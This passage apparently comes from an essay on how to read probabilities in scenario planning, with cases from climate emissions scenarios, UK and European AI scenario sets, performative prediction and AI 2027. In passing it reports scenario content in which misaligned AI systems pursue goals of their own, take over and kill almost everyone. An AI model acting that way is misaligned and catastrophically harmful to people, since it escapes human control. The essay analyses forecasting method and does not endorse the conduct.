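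Planning only for the most likely scenario misuses probabilities. A 5% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, while a 60% chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $60 million. A manager who uses the probabilities properly will spend more effort on the unlikely scenario.

Derbyshire believes that Shackle's arguments settle the debate in favor of plausibility. Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin, whose 2014 paper he discusses, think planners shouldn't have to choose between plausibility and probability. They attribute the split to three cultural clashes: between qualitative and quantitative work, between people who try to approximate prediction and people who think it impossible, and between scenario planning as an art and as a science. Despite these clashes, planners could combine the two approaches, for example by writing stories chosen for plausibility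 and then separately estimating the probability of particular events in them.

### Weights that come in anyway

Probabilities still enter into decisions when planners refuse to give them. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, which publishes scenarios for Britain's energy system, said the company applied no probabilities because it liked to believe each scenario was "equally plausible". As *The Scenario Culture* points out, that could be taken to mean that no scenario is more likely than another, which is itself a judgment about likelihood.

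National Grid also described a decision method called least worst regret, which it said did not depend on probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in that scenario. Planners find each option's largest regret across all the scenarios and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here is an invented example, with costs in millions of pounds.

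| Demand scenario | Cost of small plant | Cost of large plant | Regret, small plant | Regret, large plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

If the set contains only the low and medium scenarios, the small plant's worst regret is 2 and the large plant's is 4, so the planners build the small one. If it also contains the high scenario, the small plant's worst regret rises to 10 and they build the large one. The decision therefore depends on whether someone thought high demand was likely enough to include, because the method gives equal weight to every scenario in the set and none to those left out.

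### How three AI sets chose their scenarios

Governments and think tanks have applied these methods to AI. The UK Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how staff and outside experts grouped 27 uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against each other reduced these to 13, and a vote by experts then helped pick the five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

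The office wanted to stress-test policy, so it left out any scenario that was largely benign. None of its five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation, so counting scenarios would give good cooperation a probability of zero simply because of that choice. The scenarios also contain no new UK government policy, although the office called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing". Even a correct probability for one of them would therefore be conditional on there being no new policy, which the office did not expect.

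The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question such as whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research. The nine factors have 512 possible combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which it revised after expert feedback. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each.

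CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Excluding this pairing of two of the nine factors removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, whatever their probability.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, used a simpler design that mainly varies the pace of progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the research, extended past trends and interviewed nine experts. Based on information up to October 2025, they judged all four scenarios plausible, from a plateau at roughly 2025 levels to systems that broadly surpass people. They assigned no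 probabilities because they considered the future of AI too uncertain.

### Why five scenarios don't have a 20% chance each

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates the first UK set and puts likelihoods outside its scope. AI progress slows in two of its five new scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. If each scenario had a 20% chance, there would be a 40% chance of a slowdown. Weighting the scenarios equally in the other sets would give different probabilities for roughly the same outcome.

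| Set | Scenarios | Those in which progress stalls or slows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 5 | Plateau | 20% |
| Government Office for Science (2026) | 5 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | 40% |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 4 | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows | 50% |

The sets define a slowdown somewhat differently, but the share of slowdown scenarios depends heavily on how finely each team divided the range of outcomes. The UK team wrote two slow scenarios to contrast limited disruption with a world of cheap, open and widely misused AI. Merging them would cut the share from 40% to 25%, even if the team's views about AI stayed the same. The team also added a scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. If each scenario were given equal weight, this addition would have raised the probability of an AI-driven economic boom.

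The scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%, the total that the 20% figure assumes. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will include elements of each and could move from one to another. If a scenario counts as happening whenever some of its elements appear, all five could happen, and the total could reach 500%. If every detail has to come true, probably none will happen, and the total is close to zero.

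Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their four scenarios don't cover every plausible future. They also note that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Before anyone could give that future a probability, they would need a rule for deciding which of the four scenarios it belongs to, like the 1 mm threshold for a rainy day.

### Where likelihood comes back in

All three teams declined to rank their scenarios, but each published statements that partly do so. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to "remain highly concentrated toward 2030", yet in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and nations compete at the frontier by 2030. This suggests the office considers Open Frontier less likely than not. It also finds that commercial and security pressures will drive rapid, extensive adoption "in most futures". That phrase sounds like a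 frequency, but nobody sampled those futures at random.

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected performance levels in 2030 that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. They had little confidence in their predictions and thought a much wider range was plausible. Still, their answers are evidence against giving each of the four scenarios a 25% probability.

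CFG decided not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. Yet one of the main conclusions it published with the scenarios is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

CFG also gave its scenarios yearly scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems carry out machine learning research. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was 1.21, the same score CFG gave Take-off, the fastest of its five scenarios. The Metaculus forecasters therefore saw roughly an even chance that progress on this test in 2025 would be at least as fast as in Take-off, a scenario that readers might assume was unlikely because it was the fastest of the five.

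Forecasts that use words such as "likely" and "unlikely" are also hard to check. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the first reader will think the authors were a little unlucky, while the second will think they were badly wrong.

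## Probabilities for outcomes that depend on human choices

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast about AI may affect the outcome it predicts, because governments and companies may change their plans after reading it. Climate researchers faced a similar difficulty in 2000, when they tried to describe how much greenhouse gas people would emit over the next hundred years.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

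The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Modelers produced them from four storylines, using six computer models. The storylines differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether people put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. All of them assumed that governments would adopt no climate policy. The report gave none of the scenarios a probability and said that none was the most likely. The IPCC explains that it chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for readers to mistake for the best guess.

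The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to leaving scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC's (2007) summary of the argument, if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably assign their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling known biases.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied for the scenario team that researchers should study all potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, recount the rest of the exchange. The scenario team held that social systems are fundamentally different from natural ones, and that assigning probabilities in ignorance only disguises the ignorance as expert opinion. Emissions in 2080 depend on decisions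 that nobody has made yet, unlike the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Schneider answered that natural scientists, too, often have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure.

Schneider was right that human choice doesn't rule out probabilities. People forecast elections, for example, and others score the forecasts. But election forecasters can learn from hundreds of earlier elections, while emissions forecasters have no earlier century of industrial emissions under comparable conditions to learn from. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, added that people act on the information they receive, behavior they considered largely intractable for prediction.

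Schneider's warning came true within the year. The climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper wanted a probability range for warming by 2100, but the scenarios had no probabilities, so they treated 35 of them as equally likely. The IPCC (2007) calls this the most controversial assumption in their analysis. It gave a storyline more weight if modelers had happened to write more versions of it. Giving each of five AI scenarios a 20% chance has the same problem.

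In 2007 the IPCC avoided the problem by giving a separate range of warming for each scenario. Its simple climate model projected warming of 1.5 to 2.9°C between the end of the 20th century and 2100 in a low-emission scenario called B1, and 3.0 to 4.8°C in a higher-emission scenario called A2. Each range covers only uncertainty about how the climate responds, so readers have to decide for themselves which emissions path is more likely.

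### Two ways around the dispute

Some researchers sided with Schneider and put probability distributions on the factors that drive emissions, such as economic growth and energy efficiency. They then drew values at random and calculated the resulting emissions. But drawing each value independently can produce implausible combinations, such as very rapid economic growth with almost no technical progress.

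Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to combine this approach with storylines. Economic growth over a century depends on whether globalization continues, so assigning probabilities to growth is easier within a storyline that assumes it does. The researchers therefore chose ranges for population, income, oil resources and other inputs to suit each storyline, and ran an energy model 750 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. Without climate policy, total emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon because of differences in both the storylines and the random draws.

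They didn't estimate the probability of the storylines themselves. Suppose emissions pass some danger level in 60% of runs under one storyline and in 10% under another. If those are the only two storylines, the overall probability could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how likely each storyline is.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, questioned whether decision-makers need agreed probabilities. They doubted that experts' probabilities would settle many disagreements, since decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose numbers fit their values and priorities. They suggested starting from a policy and testing it in thousands of simulated futures. Analysts then describe the futures in which the policy fails, look for cheap ways to hedge against them, and work out how likely those futures would have to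 be to justify a different policy.

For example, suppose a government could spend $1 billion protecting its power grid, and this would prevent $10 billion of damage if a major AI-assisted cyberattack occurred. The spending is worthwhile on average if the chance of an attack is above 10%. An official who puts the chance at 15% and another who puts it at 60% can both vote for it. But if the second official's estimate were 5%, they would still have to argue about the probability.

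The method also relies on judgment. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to test, and they advise reviewers to ask which plausible futures are missing.

### The rise and fall of the highest pathway

Climate scientists later adopted a new set of emissions pathways, again without official probabilities. The highest was RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square meter that it reaches in 2100. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in the journal *Nature* that many experts, policymakers and journalists were treating RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the likely result of carrying on as before. They said it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future.

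*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that total emissions to date were within 1% of the pathway's and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match to date is weak evidence about 2100, because pathways that start from the same present can stay close for years before they separate.

In 2026 the team designing scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped the high-emissions pathway. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) quotes the team's judgment that such high emissions "have become implausible", partly because of trends in renewable energy costs. President Trump announced that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

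Nobody had given RCP8.5 a probability, so lower emissions can't show that its probability was wrong, but they are evidence against the people who presented it as the expected outcome. That mistake would have been harder to make if its designers had published even a rough figure, such as "less than 5%". When the new team called the pathway implausible, they were still judging its likelihood, but they didn't give a number either.

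The new highest scenario has lower emissions than the previous one, but warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because of uncertainty about the climate, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. The new set has no "business as usual" scenario. In the forum summary *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, MatthewDahlhausen (2026) describes scenarios with less climate policy than today, about the same, and more, so readers can now see which policy each result assumes. The scenario that continues current policy leads to about 2.9°C of warming.

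The same summary attributes much of the fall in the highest scenario to climate policy and cheap technology. If alarming studies based on RCP8.5 persuaded some governments to adopt those policies, the studies helped make that pathway less likely. Comparing the pathway with actual emissions can't show how much of the gap came from exaggeration and how much from policies that the studies prompted.

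### Forecasts that change the outcome

Announcing a forecast can make the event more likely, in which case the forecast is self-fulfilling, or less likely, in which case it is self-defeating. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Gordon Moore had noticed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry then planned around the trend, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to have similar effects in both directions. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but they also make regulation seem urgent.

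In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be right even when people react to it, provided that the forecaster knows how they will react and that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

In an invented example, an agency announces the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid each year. If it announced 0%, utilities would do nothing extra, and the chance would be 60%. The higher the number it announces, the harder the utilities work on their defenses. When it announces p, the true probability becomes

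t(p) = 0.6 − 0.4p

If the agency announces 60%, the true probability falls to 0.6 − 0.24 = 36%, so the announcement is wrong. To be right, it has to announce a number that is still true after everyone has reacted to it:

p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.6 and p ≈ 43%

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. An agency that announced 43% every year would be calibrated.

The agency could also reach a calibrated forecast by trial and error. Suppose it announces 60% for many years and finds that attacks happen in only 36% of them. A weather service could simply correct its 60% forecasts to 36%. When the agency announces 36%, however, the utilities take fewer precautions and the probability rises to about 46%. Announcing 46% lowers it to about 42%, and announcing 42% raises it to about 43%. Each error is 40% as large as the one before, so the corrections converge on about 43%.

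Repeated corrections may not lead to a consistent forecast if people react more strongly. If the true probability were 0.9 − 1.5p, where p is the published forecast, the consistent forecast would be 36%. But an agency that started at 40% would observe 30%, and if it kept changing its forecast to match what it observed, it would go on to 45%, 23% and 56%, getting further from 36% each time.

Computer scientists have studied the same process in machine learning since Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named it "performative prediction" in 2020. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the model learns from data that its own predictions helped create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people react weakly enough to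 the predictions and the model's loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

If people react to a forecast only when it reaches some threshold, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the government will impose emergency rules if the agency announces a 50% or higher chance of an attack, and the rules would cut that chance from 70% to 20%. Any forecast of 50% or more would be too high and any lower forecast would be too low, so the agency could not publish a correct number.

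Self-fulfilling forecasts can have the opposite problem, which is that more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose investors will fund a new kind of AI chip only if forecasters give it at least a 50% chance of success. The chip has an 80% chance with the funding and a 10% chance without it. A forecaster could announce either 80% or 10% and be perfectly calibrated over many such cases. The choice affects whether the chip succeeds, but calibration gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either number.

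A forecaster may also care more about influencing the outcome than about being right. In the power grid example, announcing a 100% chance of an attack would cut the actual chance to 20%, less than half the chance under the honest forecast. The utilities would presumably stop believing such announcements after a few years without an attack. Warnings about a one-off event such as the arrival of AGI don't build up a record that could expose the exaggeration.

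Nobody knows the equivalent of 0.6 − 0.4p for AGI. Forecasters would have to estimate how legislators, investors and rival governments react to a published date, and they can't publish different dates to compare the reactions. Some forecasts probably have very little effect, since one more estimate among dozens may go unnoticed. A widely read scenario may have some effect, but there is little evidence about the size of that effect or even its direction.

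### A scenario meant to change the outcome

The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates out of control. Its next major scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group thinks it is plausible enough to aim for.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes its premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. In the late 2020s the US proposes that it and China regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. Inspectors from each country monitor the other's data centers. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause development when AI systems roughly match the best human minds, and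 use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

The scenario therefore combines a wish about the United States with predictions about other countries. It simply assumes a wise American president, but it tries to justify China's agreement. It also estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Governments could test that estimate by trying to find the chips, but they won't do so unless someone proposes a deal.

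In the group's story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the authors write that it would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The 2040 date is therefore not the group's forecast, and it isn't a firm estimate even if the plan goes ahead. Alexander explains that superintelligence follows so soon after humans hand some powers of government to trusted AI systems in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the systems advised it.

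We also can't infer much about an event's probability from its omission from Plan A. A commenter on the announcement complained that the plan never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, despite strong political motives for one. Authors recommending a course of action have good reason to leave out events they don't recommend, however likely those events are. Anyone who added Plan A to a collection of scenarios and counted takeovers would be treating a preference as a forecast.

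### Forecasts that assume a policy

The two dates in Plan A illustrate a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 if governments don't deliberately slow AI down, and a 5% chance if they do. The overall probability also depends on how likely a slowdown is:

- With a 10% chance of a slowdown: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%
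- With a 50% chance of a slowdown: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%

After a promising summit between the US and China, the forecaster could cut the overall figure from 54.5% to 32.5% without changing their view of the technology. A reader who saw only the overall figures might conclude that AI research had hit an obstacle.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to the people making the decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who learns that some event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would vary under different policies, investments or diplomatic agreements.

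Many AI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments do slow it and superintelligence doesn't arrive, the forecast isn't scored as right or wrong, because its assumption didn't hold.

This lets forecasters whose date passes without superintelligence excuse the miss by calling a delayed data center or a new safety law a slowdown. To prevent this, they have to define a slowdown in advance, for example as a law or treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models. A recession or a chip shortage would then not count as a slowdown, and the forecast would still apply.

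Even with a clear definition, the forecasts that get scored may be a biased selection, because governments are more likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly. Imagine 100 possible futures, 50 with fast technical progress and 50 with slow progress. If governments never intervened, superintelligence would arrive by the deadline in 40 of the fast futures and 5 of the slow ones, or 45% overall. Suppose instead that governments slow AI down in 30 of the fast futures and none of the slow ones. In the 70 futures without a slowdown, 20 fast and 50 slow, superintelligence arrives by the deadline in 16 of the fast ones and 5 of the slow ones. That is 21 out of 70, or 30%.

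Both figures are correct, but for different questions. A forecaster who will be scored only if no slowdown happens should say 30%. An official who wants to know what would happen if governments held back needs the 45% figure, and would underestimate the danger by relying on 30%. Forecasters who publish estimates that assume no slowdown rarely specify which of the two they mean.

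## What it means to sample a story about the future

Weather forecasters use a physical model to generate an ensemble of forecasts. Most published scenarios about AI come from people's beliefs. Beliefs can also produce an ensemble if the writer draws stories from them at random.

### Drawing from one person's beliefs

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that a government takes control of a leading AI company next year. She thinks the chance that two of the company's rivals merge the year after is 60% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't.

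To draw a story, she has a computer pick a number from 1 to 100, and writes in a takeover if the number is 30 or lower. She then gets a second number for the merger. This time the cutoff is 60 if her story has a takeover in it and 10 if it doesn't. The probability of each story is the product of the probabilities at its steps:

- Takeover, then merger: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%
- Takeover, no merger: 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%
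- No takeover, but a merger: 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%
- Neither: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

If Ana draws 1,000 stories, about 250 will contain a merger. Her beliefs therefore imply a 25% chance of a merger, although she never stated that number. She could have done the arithmetic by hand for two events, but when there are fifty, each depending on the earlier ones, it is easier to draw stories and count, as Ulam did with solitaire.

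The count only gives Ana's own beliefs back to her. If her 30% should have been 5%, the 25% is wrong too.

### Other ways to choose a story

None of the scenarios described so far was drawn at random. Their authors chose them in other ways, which can produce very different stories from the same beliefs.

One option is the modal path, the most likely course of events. For Ana this is the story with no takeover and no merger. Writers usually look for it by choosing the most likely event at each step, but that doesn't always find it. Suppose a new AI law has a 60% chance of passing, in one of ten equally likely versions. If it fails, there is a 90% chance that the current rules stay. A writer who goes step by step has the law pass and ends up with a story that has a 6% chance. The most likely story, in which the law fails and the current rules stay, has a 36% chance.

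Another option is to place each milestone at its median date, by which the author gives it a 50% chance of having happened. Each date is then a reasonable central estimate, but the gaps between the dates can mislead. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one reader points out that a median of 2029 for superhuman coding and 2031 for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything doesn't imply a median gap of two years.

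Authors may also choose a story to make a point rather than for its probability, as the AI Futures Project did with Plan A. Such a story could be likely or unlikely.

A reader usually can't tell from the text alone whether a scenario is a random draw, a modal path or a piece of advocacy, because all three can have dates, characters and a sensible chain of causes.

### Writing forwards

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described AI progress from 2022 to 2026, more than a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued in the same way. He wrote the piece for a workshop he ran with Katja Grace. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) describes the plan for participants to write future histories, criticize the implausible parts of each other's, and revise.

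Kokotajlo wrote forwards because most authors work backwards, starting with an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events don't happen in order to entertain anyone or prove a point. His method is also preferable for a statistical reason, because someone who decides that AI will take over and then looks for a route may find the most likely one, but learns little about how likely a takeover is.

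In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo chose what seemed most plausible to him at each step, without any randomness. He admits that he often found his own next step implausible but couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story, and he asked anyone who later criticized him for that to produce a story they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare storytellers, since vague stories are easier to get right, but it doesn't help a reader judge how likely any event in the story was.

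A copy posted the next day is titled *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. Kokotajlo later wrote that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, but AI takes over in 2027 in his unfinished draft of the next chapter. Choosing the most likely step every time could produce a gap like this. But this is only one case, and Kokotajlo attributed the story's pace to the trends he had built it on.

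He also quotes a fellow AI researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who could write a plausible year-by-year path only for an extremely fast takeoff. If other writers have the same trouble, collections of AI stories will contain too many fast takeoffs, however carefully each author chooses the steps.

### How AI 2027 came about

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same approach with a larger team in *AI 2027*. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

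They weren't aiming for any particular ending. In the ending they reached, the US and China keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own eventually kill almost everyone. The team then added a second branch, in which the leading company slows down and humans survive, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, gives further reasons for the second ending in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The team wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. Because they added the second ending for reasons like these, the two endings do not imply a 50% chance of extinction.

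Like the AI 2027 team, Ana writes each period on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. But she uses a random number to choose what comes next, while the team mostly chose whatever seemed most plausible.

Lifland says that listing the most likely thing at each point might be "a bit degenerate", and gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Someone writing month by month would always leave it out, because it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%, so a writer with the same beliefs who covered all three years in one step would include one. The "most likely" story therefore depends on how long the steps are.

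The outcome a writer picks as likeliest also depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that an AI system ends up with the goals its developers intended, and a 10% chance of each of six other sets of goals. If they pick the likeliest of the seven, the AI has the intended goals. If they first decide whether the AI has the intended goals, they choose no, because the other six add up to 60%, and they then have to pick one of those six.

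The AI 2027 team tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, and then filled in details they knew were unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

He now thinks maybe they "should have sampled more crazy things happening", but notes that any particular event would have given critics something to attack. Someone who sampled at random from his example would have to accept that criticism, since their stories would contain about one such event every three years.

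The team's tabletop exercises are closer to an ensemble than the scenario is. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes more than 30 versions of an exercise in which 8 to 14 people play out the development of AGI. They start from the story's April 2027, the last point the group considers anywhere close to a robust prediction. The games always include cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases a world war. But the players choose their moves, so these frequencies reflect how such players behave in a four-hour game and would match their beliefs about the real world only by luck.

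### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Choosing the most likely step at each stage can distort a forecast date. For example, suppose there are ten stages between today and some AI milestone, and each independently takes one year with probability 0.7 or four years with probability 0.3.

A writer who always chooses the more likely option gives every stage one year, so the story takes ten years. The chance that all ten stages take one year is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The average stage takes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 years, so the mean for all ten stages is 19 years. The median is also 19, as the table shows.

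| Slow stages | Total time | Different paths | Chance of each path | Chance of this total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 13 years | 10 | 1.2% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 16 years | 45 | 0.52% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 19 years | 120 | 0.22% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 22 years | 210 | 0.10% | 20.0% |
| 5 or more | 25 years or more | 638 | 0.04% or less | 15.0% |

The ten-year path is the most likely single story, about 13 times as likely as any particular 19-year path. But there are 120 different 19-year paths, so 19 years is the most likely total. If the writer had drawn stories at random, 97% of them would have taken longer than ten years. The writer's beliefs about each stage could be perfectly calibrated, and it would still be an error to treat the length of the story as a forecast.

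Using each stage's median length doesn't help. That median is one year, so ten stages again add up to ten years. But the median date for finishing just two stages is year 5, because the chance that both are fast is only 49%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* similarly reports that setting every input in the group's computer models to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median of many random runs.

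Max Harms made this criticism of AI 2027 within a week of its release, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and compared the team's method to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine each step going normally. He thought that events such as a war over Taiwan, strict regulation or a criminal chief executive could slow AI progress by more than lucky breakthroughs could speed it up.

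In the comments, one reader argued that even the most likely story should have something go wrong. Another replied that even with an 80% chance of some obstacle, "no obstacle" could still be the most likely story, at 20%, if each specific obstacle had a 10% chance. Both can be right, because the first reader treated "some obstacle" as one outcome and the second counted each obstacle separately.

### When the error goes the other way

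In the ten-stage example, the story is too fast because the unlikely option at each stage is a long delay. If each stage instead took four years with probability 0.7 and one year with probability 0.3, always choosing the more likely option would give 40 years. The mean and median would both be 31 years, so the story would be nine years too slow. A writer who expects slow progress but sees a modest chance of a breakthrough at every stage would make this mistake.

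A story that takes the most likely option at every stage gives the right date if the less likely options balance out. Suppose each of ten stages independently takes one, two or three years, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The most likely durations add up to 20 years, which is also the mean and median total, although the chance that every stage takes two years is only about 0.1%.

AI 2027 gives an uncertainty range for one part of its story that allows for more delay than speed-up. In a passage that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. The passage describes this pace as "roughly our median guess" but says it could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. At five times the speed, the year's progress would take about ten weeks, which saves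 less than ten months. At a fifth of the speed, it would take five years, a delay of four years.

### What "2027" meant

When the AI 2027 project began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

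The median year for AGI can be later than the most likely year if the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that AGI arrives later. AI 2027 set its main event in the year judged most likely, used a roughly median takeoff speed, and added an ending chosen to show hope.

Many readers took the title as the group's forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer".

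Two months later, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old modal year, 2027, with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so the comparison made the change look a year bigger than it was. The group acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and it has since published new forecasts.

Harms had predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished the authors had warned of this more visibly. Lifland replied in the comments that a stronger warning might have made them less credible to readers who weren't used to such caveats. That may be true, but without a stronger warning, the most visible number in the scenario was one that matched none of the medians.

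### What an improbable story is good for

Any sufficiently detailed story about the future is improbable, even if it turns out to be true. In the ten-stage example, one of the paths has to happen, but none has more than a 2.8% chance. So the fact that events almost certainly won't follow a scenario exactly is a weak objection to it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a concrete path in full makes them notice questions and connections they had missed, or realize that something is more or less likely than they thought. It also lets people check years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the same course.

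For example, the team spent a while trying to write a hopeful ending in which humanity has plenty of time to make AI safe, instead of a lucky two or three months. According to Lifland, they struggled to make it realistic because the countries involved would have to behave in ways that were hard to believe. It is easier to propose that companies pause until AI is safe than to write what China does during the pause. The team's difficulty is some evidence that a long pause was unlikely, although they may have failed to think of the right story. Plan A later included a much longer slowdown, but only by assuming that the US government makes good choices.

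Lifland had helped run a workshop based on a similar idea, described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024). Each participant wrote a five-stage story leading to superintelligence. In groups of three, they then asked how their own forecasts would change if they saw another person's story come true up to a given stage.

For example, Ana might give superintelligence a 40% chance by 2035, but 70% if AI companies automate coding by the end of 2027, as they do in Ben's story. Her 70% can be useful even if the rest of Ben's story is wrong. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and people generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The survey didn't measure whether their forecasts improved.

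A story can also represent many others that would lead to the same decision. A planner may only need to know whether the milestone in the ten-stage example is more than 15 years away. A particular 19-year story has a 0.22% chance, but all the stories in which the milestone takes more than 15 years have a combined chance of 85%. The planner can use the 19-year story to think through what a long wait would involve, but can't work out the 85% from that story alone.

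## How many scenarios are needed, and how independent they must be

Ana drew 1,000 stories at random from her beliefs, but the published sets of AI scenarios contain about five each. Even if each set were a random sample, it would be far too small to estimate a probability by counting.

### Sampling error

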